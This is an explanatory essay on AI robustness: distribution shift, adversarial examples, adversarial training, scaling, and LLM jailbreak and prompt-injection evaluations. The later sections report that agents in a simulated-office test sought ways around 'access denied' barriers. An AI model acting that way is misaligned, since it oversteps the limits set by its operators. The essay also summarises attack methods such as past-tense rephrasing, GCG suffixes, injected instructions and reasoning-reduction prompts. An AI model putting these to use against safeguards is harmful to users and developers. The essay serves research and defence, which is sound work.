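# Do AI systems need a different development method to be robust?

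## The standard pipeline and why a good test score does not show robustness

Robustness is a trained model's ability to keep giving correct or safe outputs when its inputs differ from its training data. The difference may be accidental, such as fog on a lens or a new brand of hospital scanner, or someone may have created it to make the model fail. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) calls robustness to accidental differences non-adversarial and robustness to deliberate ones adversarial.

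Most developers build models with the standard pipeline. They collect data, train a model to make few errors on average, test it on data they held back, release it, and patch the failures that turn up in use. Researchers have long disputed whether this method can produce robust models, and much of the dispute is about what a test score measures.

### From data to release

Take a model that sorts photographs. The developer gathers n pairs (x, y), where x is a picture and y its correct label, and picks a loss function ℓ, which puts a number on how wrong an answer is. Training then adjusts the model f to lower its average loss over those pairs:

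(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The developer wants to lower the expected loss, E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], over every picture the model might receive. Nobody can compute this, so the developer lowers the average loss on the training examples instead. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) explain in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* that for this to work, the training examples and the later inputs must come from the same probability distribution. If they do, the training average converges to the expected loss as the number of examples grows.

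The test rests on the same assumption. The developer keeps a random sample of the collected data out of training and measures the finished model on it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a good result as a kind of contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. This contract is useful but narrow. A model with 99% accuracy can be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 1% of the data, and the contract doesn't cover data from a different distribution.

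General-purpose systems such as chatbots go through a longer version of the process. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides it into six stages: data collection, pre-training on billions or trillions of examples, post-training to refine the model, integration with filters and other software, release, and monitoring with updates. Pre-training a language model still minimises an average error, in this case the error in predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. Bengio and colleagues point out that this objective only partly matches developers' goal of a product that gives accurate and helpful information.

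Leading developers already add a good deal to this core. They train models to refuse harmful requests, test them with red teams (people or programs that play the attacker), and monitor their use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes layers of protection, including isolated test environments during research, alignment tests, close monitoring of internal use, and safeguards against misuse after release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety document for those two models, has separate evaluations for jailbreaks and prompt injection. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads.

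A fair assessment of current practice therefore has to consider these additions as well as average accuracy. More probably has to change, though, because Bengio and colleagues report that people could get past safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense or writing it in a language uncommon in the training data. Developers can train against each such trick once they know of it, but Bengio and colleagues conclude that no combination of safeguards is perfectly reliable.

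### When the data change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Tamang and colleagues distinguish two forms. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. For example, a model trained on pictures of dogs on grass might be given a picture of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. In semantic shift, the relation between inputs and answers changes, as when a model trained to recognize only "cat" and "dog" is given a picture of a fox.

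The causes are mostly ordinary. Someone assembling a dataset of handwritten characters throws out the illegible ones, although people still write them. A model that predicts electricity demand from past usage, temperature and humidity becomes less accurate as the climate changes and households adopt renewable energy. In both cases, the average loss on the training data is not a good estimate of the loss in real use, and testing on a random sample of the old data cannot reveal the problem because the sample has the same gaps.

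Sometimes relying on the wrong feature makes a model more accurate on its data set. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink helped predict the label, so the most accurate model for that data set had to use it. But the ink would be missing in a clinic that used the model before a doctor had examined the patient.

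### Equal scores, different models

D'Amour and colleagues argued that even where the data contain no such trap, a high test score often does not identify a sound model. They call a pipeline underspecified when it could return many different models with equally good test scores. Training produces one of them more or less by chance, and the models may behave quite differently once the data shift.

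A simple epidemic model shows how two sets of parameters can fit the same data but predict different outcomes. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate per day and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The early data determine only this difference, not β and D separately. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.4 and D = 5 and when β = 0.3 and D = 10, so both settings fit the early curve equally well. But the first predicts that about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 30%. D'Amour and colleagues produced pairs whose predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude, and the choice between them depended on where the fitting procedure started.

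Their main evidence came from neural networks. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed between runs. On ordinary test images, the 50 models performed almost identically, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. The team then ran stress tests, which test a model on inputs altered in a chosen way. On heavily pixelated images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The fall in average accuracy is ordinary distribution shift, which affected all 50 models, but the wider spread between models is due to underspecification. The standard test scores did little to predict which models would do best on the stress tests.

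The size of the effect varied. The standard deviation was only 0.3 points on brightened images, but about twice the ordinary figure on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. A small medical example is more worrying. Ten classifiers for diabetic eye disease, identical except for their random starting point in the last phase of training, diverged more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set. The study is from 2020 and its models are small by present standards, although the spread also appeared in the larger, more accurate image model that the team tested. Whether much greater scale would remove the spread is a separate question. With the current pipeline, two developers can follow the same training procedure, report the same score, and unknowingly release models that differ in robustness.

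### When someone chooses the input

Attackers are a harder problem than drift because they search for the model's failures. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often slightly, to make a model err. Such inputs hardly ever occur naturally, so they add almost nothing to the expected loss, and minimising that loss barely constrains the model's behaviour on them.

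Very small alterations can be enough, and a linear classifier shows why. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has three colour values per pixel, which gives the classifier 3,072 inputs, each between 0 and 1. In this example, the classifier multiplies each input by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the sum is positive and "dog" if it is negative.

Now the attacker lowers each input that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises each input that has a negative weight by the same amount. That is eight steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, which a person would barely notice. Each change moves the score by only 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003, but all 3,072 changes move it in the same direction, for a total of 0.96. A picture that scored 0.5 for "cat" now scores −0.46, and the classifier labels it "dog".

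Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect. If each input moves up or down by 8/255 with equal probability, the changes largely cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.017. A developer could add noise to thousands of test images, see hardly any new errors, and still have a model that fails under attack on nearly all of them.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that many small changes to the inputs can add up to a large change in a linear classifier's score. If each input changes by at most ε, the average size of a weight is m and there are n inputs, the score can move by ε × m × n, which grows with the number of inputs even when ε stays the same. In the paper's test, a linear classifier told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. Changes with ε at 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%, though they were visible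 and left the digits readable.

The attacker's change must leave the correct label the same, or the result is just an input from a different class. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) formalizes this for linear classifiers by showing that an adversarial example exists when the input lies closer to the classifier's boundary between the classes than to the true boundary.

Goodfellow and colleagues believed that deep networks fail for the same reason, because designers make them nearly linear so that they are easy to train. Their quick attack, which treats the network as linear around the given picture, reliably fooled deep networks. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports measurements showing significant non-linearity between a picture and its attacked version, with more in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The linear sum shows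 how tiny changes can add up, but it explains at best part of why deep networks fail.

Goodfellow and colleagues also noted in the 2014 paper that a large enough neural network can in principle represent a function that resists these attacks. The standard training objective does not require such a function. If they are right, the weakness comes at least partly from that objective, and changing the training could reduce it.

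### What a robustness claim has to state

No model withstands every possible change, since an attacker with a free hand could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may change, know and spend. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define the permitted changes for images as all valid pictures z whose distance from the original x is at most ε:

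d(x, z) ≤ ε

A robustness claim covers input changes up to size ε, so it must also specify how size is measured. The linear example used the largest change to any single input, which researchers write as ℓ∞. Another common choice is ordinary straight-line distance, ℓ2. The claim also depends on the attacker's knowledge and effort. AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's test suite, combines three attacks that have full access to the network's internals with one that uses only its outputs and can make up to 5,000 queries per run.

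Prompts are harder to treat this way, because there is no agreed distance at which a harmless rewording becomes a new request. Instead, a threat model for a chatbot or an agent usually has to specify which text the attacker controls.

Once the threat model is fixed, three figures describe a classifier:

- Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model gets right.
- Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right after a given set of attacks within the radius.
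- Certified accuracy is the share for which someone has proved that no change within the radius can make the model err.

Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 pictures correctly. Attacks fool it on 30 of those 90, and a verifier (a program that tries to prove properties of a network) proves that no permitted attack can fool it on 40 of them. The model's robust accuracy is then 60%, and its certified accuracy is 40%. The share of pictures it would classify correctly under every permitted attack lies between the two. Robust accuracy is an upper estimate because the attacks tried may have been too weak, and a stronger one can lower the figure without any change to the model.

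Published models are often less robust than first reported. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack and a version requiring slightly more computation on over 50 published models, they found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all cases but one. For 13 models the gap was more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack became a standard test, but it too proved insufficient. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) examined a defence that gives a network several noisy copies of each picture at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. Most attacks follow the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. The defence scrambled the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. The team worked around the scrambling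 step by step, using 100 CIFAR-10 pictures and a perturbation radius of 8/255.

| Attack | Pictures still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| Gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| + computed on a copy that combines predictions by a simple average | 32.6% |
| + gradient averaged over the random noise | 27.5% |
| + further tuning and a different loss function | 11.3% |
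| Combined with a second team's attack | 10.9% |

Every row describes the same defence. None of the techniques was new, so the 61.8% reflected how hard anyone had tried to break the defence. Errors in an evaluation can instead make a defence look worse than it is, as when a bug in an earlier version of this one allowed changes up to ten times the permitted size. Owotogbe and colleagues warn that outdated tests can also give a false sense of security. They found that only five of 28 open-source tools for testing robustness were under active development in January 2026.

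Certified accuracy cannot fall in this way. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues explain in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that some verifiers give up precision to handle larger networks. Such a verifier may fail to prove that a robust network is robust, but it will not certify one that is not. The certified share is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy. A better verifier can raise it, and if the proof is sound, no attack within the radius can push accuracy below it. The guarantee covers only the threat model, so a proof about brightness changes of 8/255 does not apply to a rotated picture. It is also hard to obtain for large networks. Those in the main verification competition have at most a few million parameters, while large language models have hundreds of billions.

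### The competing answers

Researchers disagree about how to make AI systems robust. Some would keep the standard pipeline and scale it up, expecting that fewer inputs will be unfamiliar to larger models trained on more varied data. Others would change the training, for instance by including inputs designed to fool the model or by changing the pre-training data. A stricter group wants proofs, either about the network alone or about the whole system around it. Security engineers tend to assume that someone will eventually fool the model, so they would design the system to limit the harm. Some argue for treating robustness as ongoing maintenance, with monitoring and updates for as long as the model is in use. Safety engineers would validate AI much as they validate other safety-critical systems, using a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

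## Whether scale alone makes models robust

The simplest of these answers is to keep the standard pipeline but train larger models on more varied data, let them reason for longer before answering, and patch the failures that remain. Companies already pay for size, data and reasoning to make their products more capable, whereas many defences against attack make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

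Earlier research gives this plan some support. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of image classifiers in which larger networks and more unlabelled pre-training data both improved robustness to attack. However, it also cites systems that became superhuman at a task through trial and error but still failed against simple attacks.

### What theory says about size

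Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model needs a great many parameters to fit noisy data closely without becoming highly sensitive to small changes in its input. They measure the sensitivity of a model f by its Lipschitz constant, L, the smallest number for which

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ L × ‖x − z‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and z, where ‖x − z‖ is the straight-line distance between them. Suppose a model scores a cat at 1 and a dog at −1, and its label changes at 0. If L = 10, an attacker has to move the cat picture a distance of at least 0.1 to change the label. If L = 1, the distance is at least 1, which in the theorem's standard examples is about the length of a whole input.

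For a model with p parameters that closely fits n noisy examples, each with d input values, Bubeck and Sellke showed that, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

L ≥ √(nd/p)

For 50,000 small colour pictures with 3,072 values each, nd is about 154 million. A model with one parameter per picture has a sensitivity of at least about 55. The minimum falls to 10 with about 1.5 million parameters and to 1 with about 150 million. Each tenfold reduction in the minimum takes a hundred times as many parameters.

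The result depends on three assumptions:

- The labels contain some noise. The bound applies to models that fit the training data more closely than this noise should allow, which means they have memorised part of it.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions. Under isoperimetry, a function with low sensitivity gives nearly the same output for almost all inputs.
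- The parameters are not enormous, and a small change in them makes only a small change in the function.

The proof starts with a single function and random labels of +1 and −1. If the function has low sensitivity, isoperimetry keeps its output close to one value, so it is unlikely to match both kinds of label. The chance that it fits all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²). That chance is tiny unless L² is at least about nd/p.

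*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the result to inputs that lack isoperimetry. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) gives explicit constants, including a factor of 1/512, which alone would reduce the 10 in the example to about 0.02. The example therefore shows how the bound changes with size but does not give a threshold for real models.

More importantly, the theorem shows that a model with too few parameters must be sensitive somewhere, but a model with enough parameters can still be very sensitive. Standard training rewards correct answers on the training examples, and a large network can give those answers with almost any L above the minimum. A high L also doesn't mean that every picture is easy to attack, because L describes the steepest point of the function and the rest may be nearly flat. A developer can also avoid the bound by stopping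 training before the model memorises the noise.

Bubeck and Sellke compared their theorem with experiments on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits. Robust accuracy jumped from roughly 10% to roughly 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The theorem suggests that 1 to 10 million parameters are needed if the pictures vary in only 15 to 150 independent ways. For ImageNet, the same reasoning suggests 10 to 100 billion, while the robustly trained networks of 2021 had at most about a billion. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative. The MNIST networks had also been trained for robustness, so the experiments are evidence that size helps such training but don't show what size does without it.

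### Larger language models without safety training

Howe and colleagues studied this question in language models, using ten sizes of Pythia, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from the newer Qwen2.5 family. They fine-tuned each model on 20,000 examples of a classification task, such as recognising spam or deciding whether a film review was positive. Their main attack, GCG, adds ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of the text, then uses the gradient to find replacements for those tokens that push the model towards the wrong answer. They counted only examples that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so that a weak model's ordinary mistakes would not be mistaken for a lack of robustness.

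Larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one about fifty times smaller. On a task that asked which of two words was longer, size made no apparent difference. Among the Qwen2.5 models, size helped somewhat on film reviews but not on spam. Accuracy without an attack was a poor guide to robustness, since even the smallest Pythia model classified at least 98% of the spam test correctly.

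In one test, Howe and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 chat models harmful requests with an attack attached, and the larger the model, the less often it complied. They suspect that the larger models had learned more from the safety training these models had already gone through.

Their experiments with adversarial training support this explanation. In each round, they attacked 200 more examples and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and clean text. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, although each round required more computation. Adversarial training used little computation compared with pre-training. For Pythia on the spam task, an attack that used 0.0001% of the pre-training computation succeeded half the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the pre-training computation, the same attack succeeded less than 10%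 of the time.

This is good evidence that patches require few resources, but the ones tested covered a limited range of attacks. When the team moved the attack from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their new robustness and small models kept less. When the team moved it to the beginning, no model reliably kept its new robustness.

The attackers could also use more computation. In the spam experiments, Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. At every model size, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could maintain that success rate by less than doubling its own. But the attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew. If that trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large, adversarially trained model will take more computation than defending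 it. This prediction extrapolates from classifiers with at most about 12 billion parameters and assumes that the defender keeps training on attacks as the model grows.

### More time to reason

Developers can also scale the computation a model uses when it answers. OpenAI researchers studied this with two of the company's reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). They wrote that larger pre-training runs had brought limited improvements in adversarial robustness, if any, but they expected longer reasoning to help more. They changed only how long the models reasoned and did not train them against the attacks in the study.

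In one experiment, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text that an attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, add one to the correct answer, or multiply the correct answer by seven. One attack filled the block with many examples of the wrong behaviour. Longer blocks made this attack more successful, but for any given length the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The pattern was the same when the attacker hid instructions in web pages that the model read to answer factual questions.

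The results with human attackers were less dramatic. Forty red-teamers tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's content rules without knowing how much reasoning each version used. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest, with almost no change across the three levels in between. When the team tried successful prompts on versions they had not been written for, the prompts worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

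More reasoning gave little protection when the rule itself was unclear. An automated attacker had up to 25 tries to extract information about harmful subjects, and it succeeded within a few tries at every reasoning level. It usually removed the harmful purpose from the request and asked for general information that has both good and bad uses. Zaremba and colleagues attribute its success more to a mismatch between their grader and the model's rules than to a lack of robustness. Even so, a chatbot's developer has to decide which of these requests the model should answer, however much the model reasons.

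Attackers can also target the reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to fool, though a monitor could flag answers that used unusually little computation. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and Jiachen T., 2025) confirmed that smaller, openly available models also benefit from longer reasoning, but found that longer reasoning consistently makes a model less robust when the attacker can see the reasoning steps. Hiding the steps does not fully solve this, because attackers may be able to extract them or exploit the tools the model uses while reasoning.

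How much longer reasoning improves robustness also seems to depend on earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that it helps most when the attacked inputs resemble the training data, and reports experiments in which models that were already robust gained more from it. Less robust models also benefited when the attacks made smaller changes to the inputs. If this is right, longer reasoning adds to robustness training but cannot replace it.

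### Unfamiliar inputs without an attacker

The case for scale is stronger for ordinary distribution shift, where no attacker is searching for gaps in the training data. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 that accepts images on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because image classifiers had mislabeled them. Accuracy generally rose as the model reasoned for longer.

Accuracy also rose on ordinary photographs in a separate test. This makes the ImageNet-A result harder to interpret, since a model can improve on unusual photographs by getting better at classifying photographs in general. Better robustness to the shift would mean a smaller gap in accuracy between ordinary and unusual photographs. The distinction may not matter much to a user who only wants fewer mistakes on unusual ones.

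OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, describes a test of how agents handle unfamiliar situations at work. In simulated office tasks, an agent runs into a barrier such as an "access denied" message. OpenAI wrote the test after it finished training Astra, so the model could not have learned these cases. Astra looked for a way around the barrier in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

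Scale is only one possible cause of this large improvement on new cases, because OpenAI had also trained Astra on many examples of how to behave in such environments and penalised unauthorised actions. The company says the test covers mostly low-stakes situations and that good results on it do not show that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

### Attacks on the models of 2026

The best evidence for the current way of developing models comes from tests of prompt injection. Gray Swan, a security firm, collects these attacks, and the main developers publish results on its benchmark. The figures below give the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the figures published with Claude Opus 5, and the rest come from OpenAI's card for Astra.

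| Model | Published with | Attacks succeeding within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |

Both developers made large improvements within a single model generation. The two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differ, so the attacks or settings were probably different, and the table is not a reliable direct comparison of Opus 5 with Astra.

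Developers report similar results from their own tests. On OpenAI's internal test of injected instructions, 96.23% of attacks failed against GPT-5.6 Sol and 99.79% failed against Astra. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it includes. Anthropic also found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak when it tested the model's cyber safeguards. But when it tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Evidently, a model that resists hidden instructions may still follow harmful ones given openly.

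Low attack success rates can also rise quickly with repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an earlier Gray Swan test in which strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Success rates depend on the setting too. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200.

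Fixed collections of attacks can make a model look safer than it is, for the same reason that AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of some image classifiers. In October 2025, researchers reported that published defences for language models did much worse against attackers who adapted to them. Astra's 8.5% comes from 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan had already collected, so an attacker who studied Astra might do better. OpenAI also tested jailbreaks with attackers that adapted to the model's answers, and Astra again performed better than earlier models.

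Size does not clearly explain these improvements. When Anthropic tested its models in a browser without added safeguards, attacks succeeded 12.0% of the time against Haiku 4.5, the smallest model in its family, 13.8% against the mid-sized Sonnet 4.5, and 8.0% against the largest, Opus 4.5. Newer models are not always more robust either. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, noted that Opus 4.8 had become worse at resisting prompt injection even as its other capabilities improved, and thought this was probably because Anthropic had removed some of the relevant training. That is an outsider's guess, but it fits what Howe and colleagues found when they varied size and training separately.

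OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement on prompt injection to training with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. It used GPT-Red to find instructions that would mislead the model, then trained the model to ignore them while still completing the user's task. For jailbreaks, half the prompts in OpenAI's fixed tests came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, and Astra still refused at high rates. The improvement therefore seems to extend beyond the attacks used in training, but OpenAI obtained it by adding adversarial training to the standard pipeline.

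## Training on attacks

OpenAI's work with GPT-Red is a recent example of adversarial training, in which a developer attacks a model throughout training and teaches it to answer correctly anyway. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, where they can measure its benefits and drawbacks more precisely than in chatbots.

### Searching for the worst input

The standard pipeline minimises the average loss over the training examples. Adversarial training also minimises an average, but it counts each example at the highest loss an attacker could cause:

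min_θ (1/n) Σ max_{‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε} ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ)

θ stands for the model's weights, δᵢ is the change to picture i, and ε is the radius. The formula describes two nested loops. The inner loop keeps the weights fixed and searches for the change that raises the loss most. The outer loop keeps that change fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture. The search then starts again, because an attack on the old weights may not work on the new ones.

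Madry and colleagues proposed in 2017 that the inner loop should use projected gradient descent, or PGD, which is still the usual choice. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used ten search steps of size α = 2/255 within a radius of 8/255. For each picture, the search works as follows:

1. Add a small random change within the radius.
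2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each colour value in the picture.
3. Move each value by α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Pull any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the planned number of steps is complete.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to one formula:

δ ← clip(δ + α × sign(∇ℓ), −ε, ε)

If a colour value is 100 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the attack may move it anywhere between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the loss rises with brightness, the next steps take it to 105, 107 and then 109, which is over the limit and is reset to 108. The other values in the picture change at the same time, so the gradient for this value may later reverse and move it down again.

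Earlier versions of adversarial training computed each attack in a single step. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) states that this makes a network robust to other single-step attacks but not to projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several steps. Even PGD may miss the most harmful change to an input, because the loss can have several peaks and the search climbs only one of them. Certified training avoids this problem by minimising a provable upper limit on the loss.

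### The cost in computation

An ordinary update needs a forward pass, which computes the model's answer, and a backward pass, which computes how to change the weights. Each search step needs another forward and backward pass to compute how to change the picture. An update with K search steps therefore takes about K + 1 times as much computation as an ordinary one, or about eleven times as much for ten steps.

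Bartoldson and colleagues made a more detailed count and estimated that training on attacks takes about nine times as much compute as ordinary training. If a forward pass takes one unit of compute, an ordinary backward pass takes about two, so an ordinary update takes three. A search step needs gradients for the picture but not for the weights, which halves the compute for its backward pass. Each step therefore takes two units, and ten steps take 20. An extra forward pass on the unaltered picture takes one unit, and the final update, which uses both versions of the picture, takes six. The total is 27 units.

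Shafahi and colleagues timed standard and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. Standard training took 780 minutes, and adversarial training with seven search steps took 5,418. Their faster "free" method took 785 minutes. It computes the gradients for the weights and the picture in the same backward pass, and it uses each batch of pictures several times in a row so that the attack can build up.

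Under a 20-step attack, the standard model's accuracy fell from 95.0% to zero. The seven-step model was still 45.8% accurate and the free model 46.8%. The saving in computation may have come with some loss of robustness, though. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, a model trained by the free method scores 41.5%, and the original model of Madry and colleagues scores 44.0%.

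### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a classifier less accurate on unaltered pictures. Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that this is unavoidable for some data. In their example, each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals 1 or −1 and usually matches the label, while each weak feature is only slightly correlated with the label.

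Suppose the strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, and each of 100 weak features has an average of 0.3 in the direction of the label and random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of the weak features is then 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so a classifier that uses it is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.6 can move that mean to −0.3, which makes the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. The same attacker cannot reverse the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that relies on that feature alone is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

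Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit for every classifier of such data. If the strong feature matches the label with probability p, a classifier with an ordinary error rate of e has a robust accuracy of at most

e × p/(1 − p)

When p is 95% and the error rate is 1%, the limit is 19%. More examples would not raise the limit, because it comes from the distribution.

Hongyang Zhang and colleagues, also in 2019, gave developers a way to choose a point on this trade-off. They divided the robust error into pictures that the model gets wrong without any attack and pictures that it gets right but that lie within the attacker's reach of a boundary. In the earlier example of 100 pictures, where the model misclassified ten and attacks fooled it on another 30, the two parts are 10% and 30%. Their method, TRADES, treats the parts separately by minimising

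ℓ(f(x), y) + β × max D(f(x), f(x + δ))

where D measures how much the attack changes the model's output. A higher β puts more weight on robustness and less on clean accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues set it to 5.

Raghunathan and colleagues replied in 2020 that the loss of accuracy can also come from a shortage of data. They showed that adversarial training can make a model less accurate even when an accurate and robust model exists, because the training sample can be too small to identify it. In their experiments, they used a standard model to label extra examples, and adding these to the training data improved both clean and robust accuracy.

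Later results support this reply, at least in part. RobustBench has two CIFAR-10 models from a single 2024 paper. One, trained without extra pictures, has a clean accuracy of 85.3% and a robust accuracy of 57.1%. The other, a slightly smaller network trained with 20 million synthetic pictures, reaches 92.2% and 67.7%. The leaderboard's best results over time show the same pattern. These are its figures for CIFAR-10 as of April 2026, with a radius of 8/255:

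| Published | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| n/a | Standard | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| 2018 | PGD | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled pictures | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Larger network and extra pictures | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic pictures | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic pictures | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The last model is only about one point less accurate on clean pictures than the standard network in the first row. This gap understates how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust, because the standard network is much smaller and was trained without the extra pictures. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) matched 184 of 186 robust models with standard models of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the robust models were less accurate by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and by 8.5 points on ImageNet at the smaller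 radius of 4/255. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the gap was 17.5 points. About half of these comparisons used a similar architecture because nobody had published a standard accuracy for the exact one. When Bunzel kept only exact matches, the CIFAR-100 gap fell to 14.0 points and the other two hardly changed.

How much accuracy a robust model gives up depends on which standard model it is compared with. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's study had an average clean accuracy (accuracy on ordinary pictures) of 93.65%, while the best standard model reached 99.5%. The robust models therefore made almost thirteen times as many mistakes on ordinary pictures. Combining a standard and a robust classifier recovers some of the loss. One such combination on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 95.19% and a robust accuracy of 69.71%.

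Harder tasks are much further from a usable result. The best CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench in April 2026 classified 75.22% of clean pictures correctly and 42.66% under attack.

### How far more computation can go

Bartoldson and colleagues investigated whether scale could close the remaining gap in robustness. They carried out 238 training runs, with over 10²² arithmetic operations in total. The networks had 6 to 316 million parameters, and the training sets contained 5 to 100 million synthetic pictures at seven levels of quality. The team then fitted the test loss to a formula:

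L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow. E is the loss that remains no matter how large they get, though more realistic synthetic pictures lower it.

According to the formula, the previous record holder was too large for its training budget and had been trained on too few pictures. Using this result, Bartoldson and colleagues matched that model's robustness with 20% less computation. With the same computation, they trained a network less than a third of the size and reached 71.59%, compared with the earlier model's 70.69%. Their largest run produced the 73.71% in the table.

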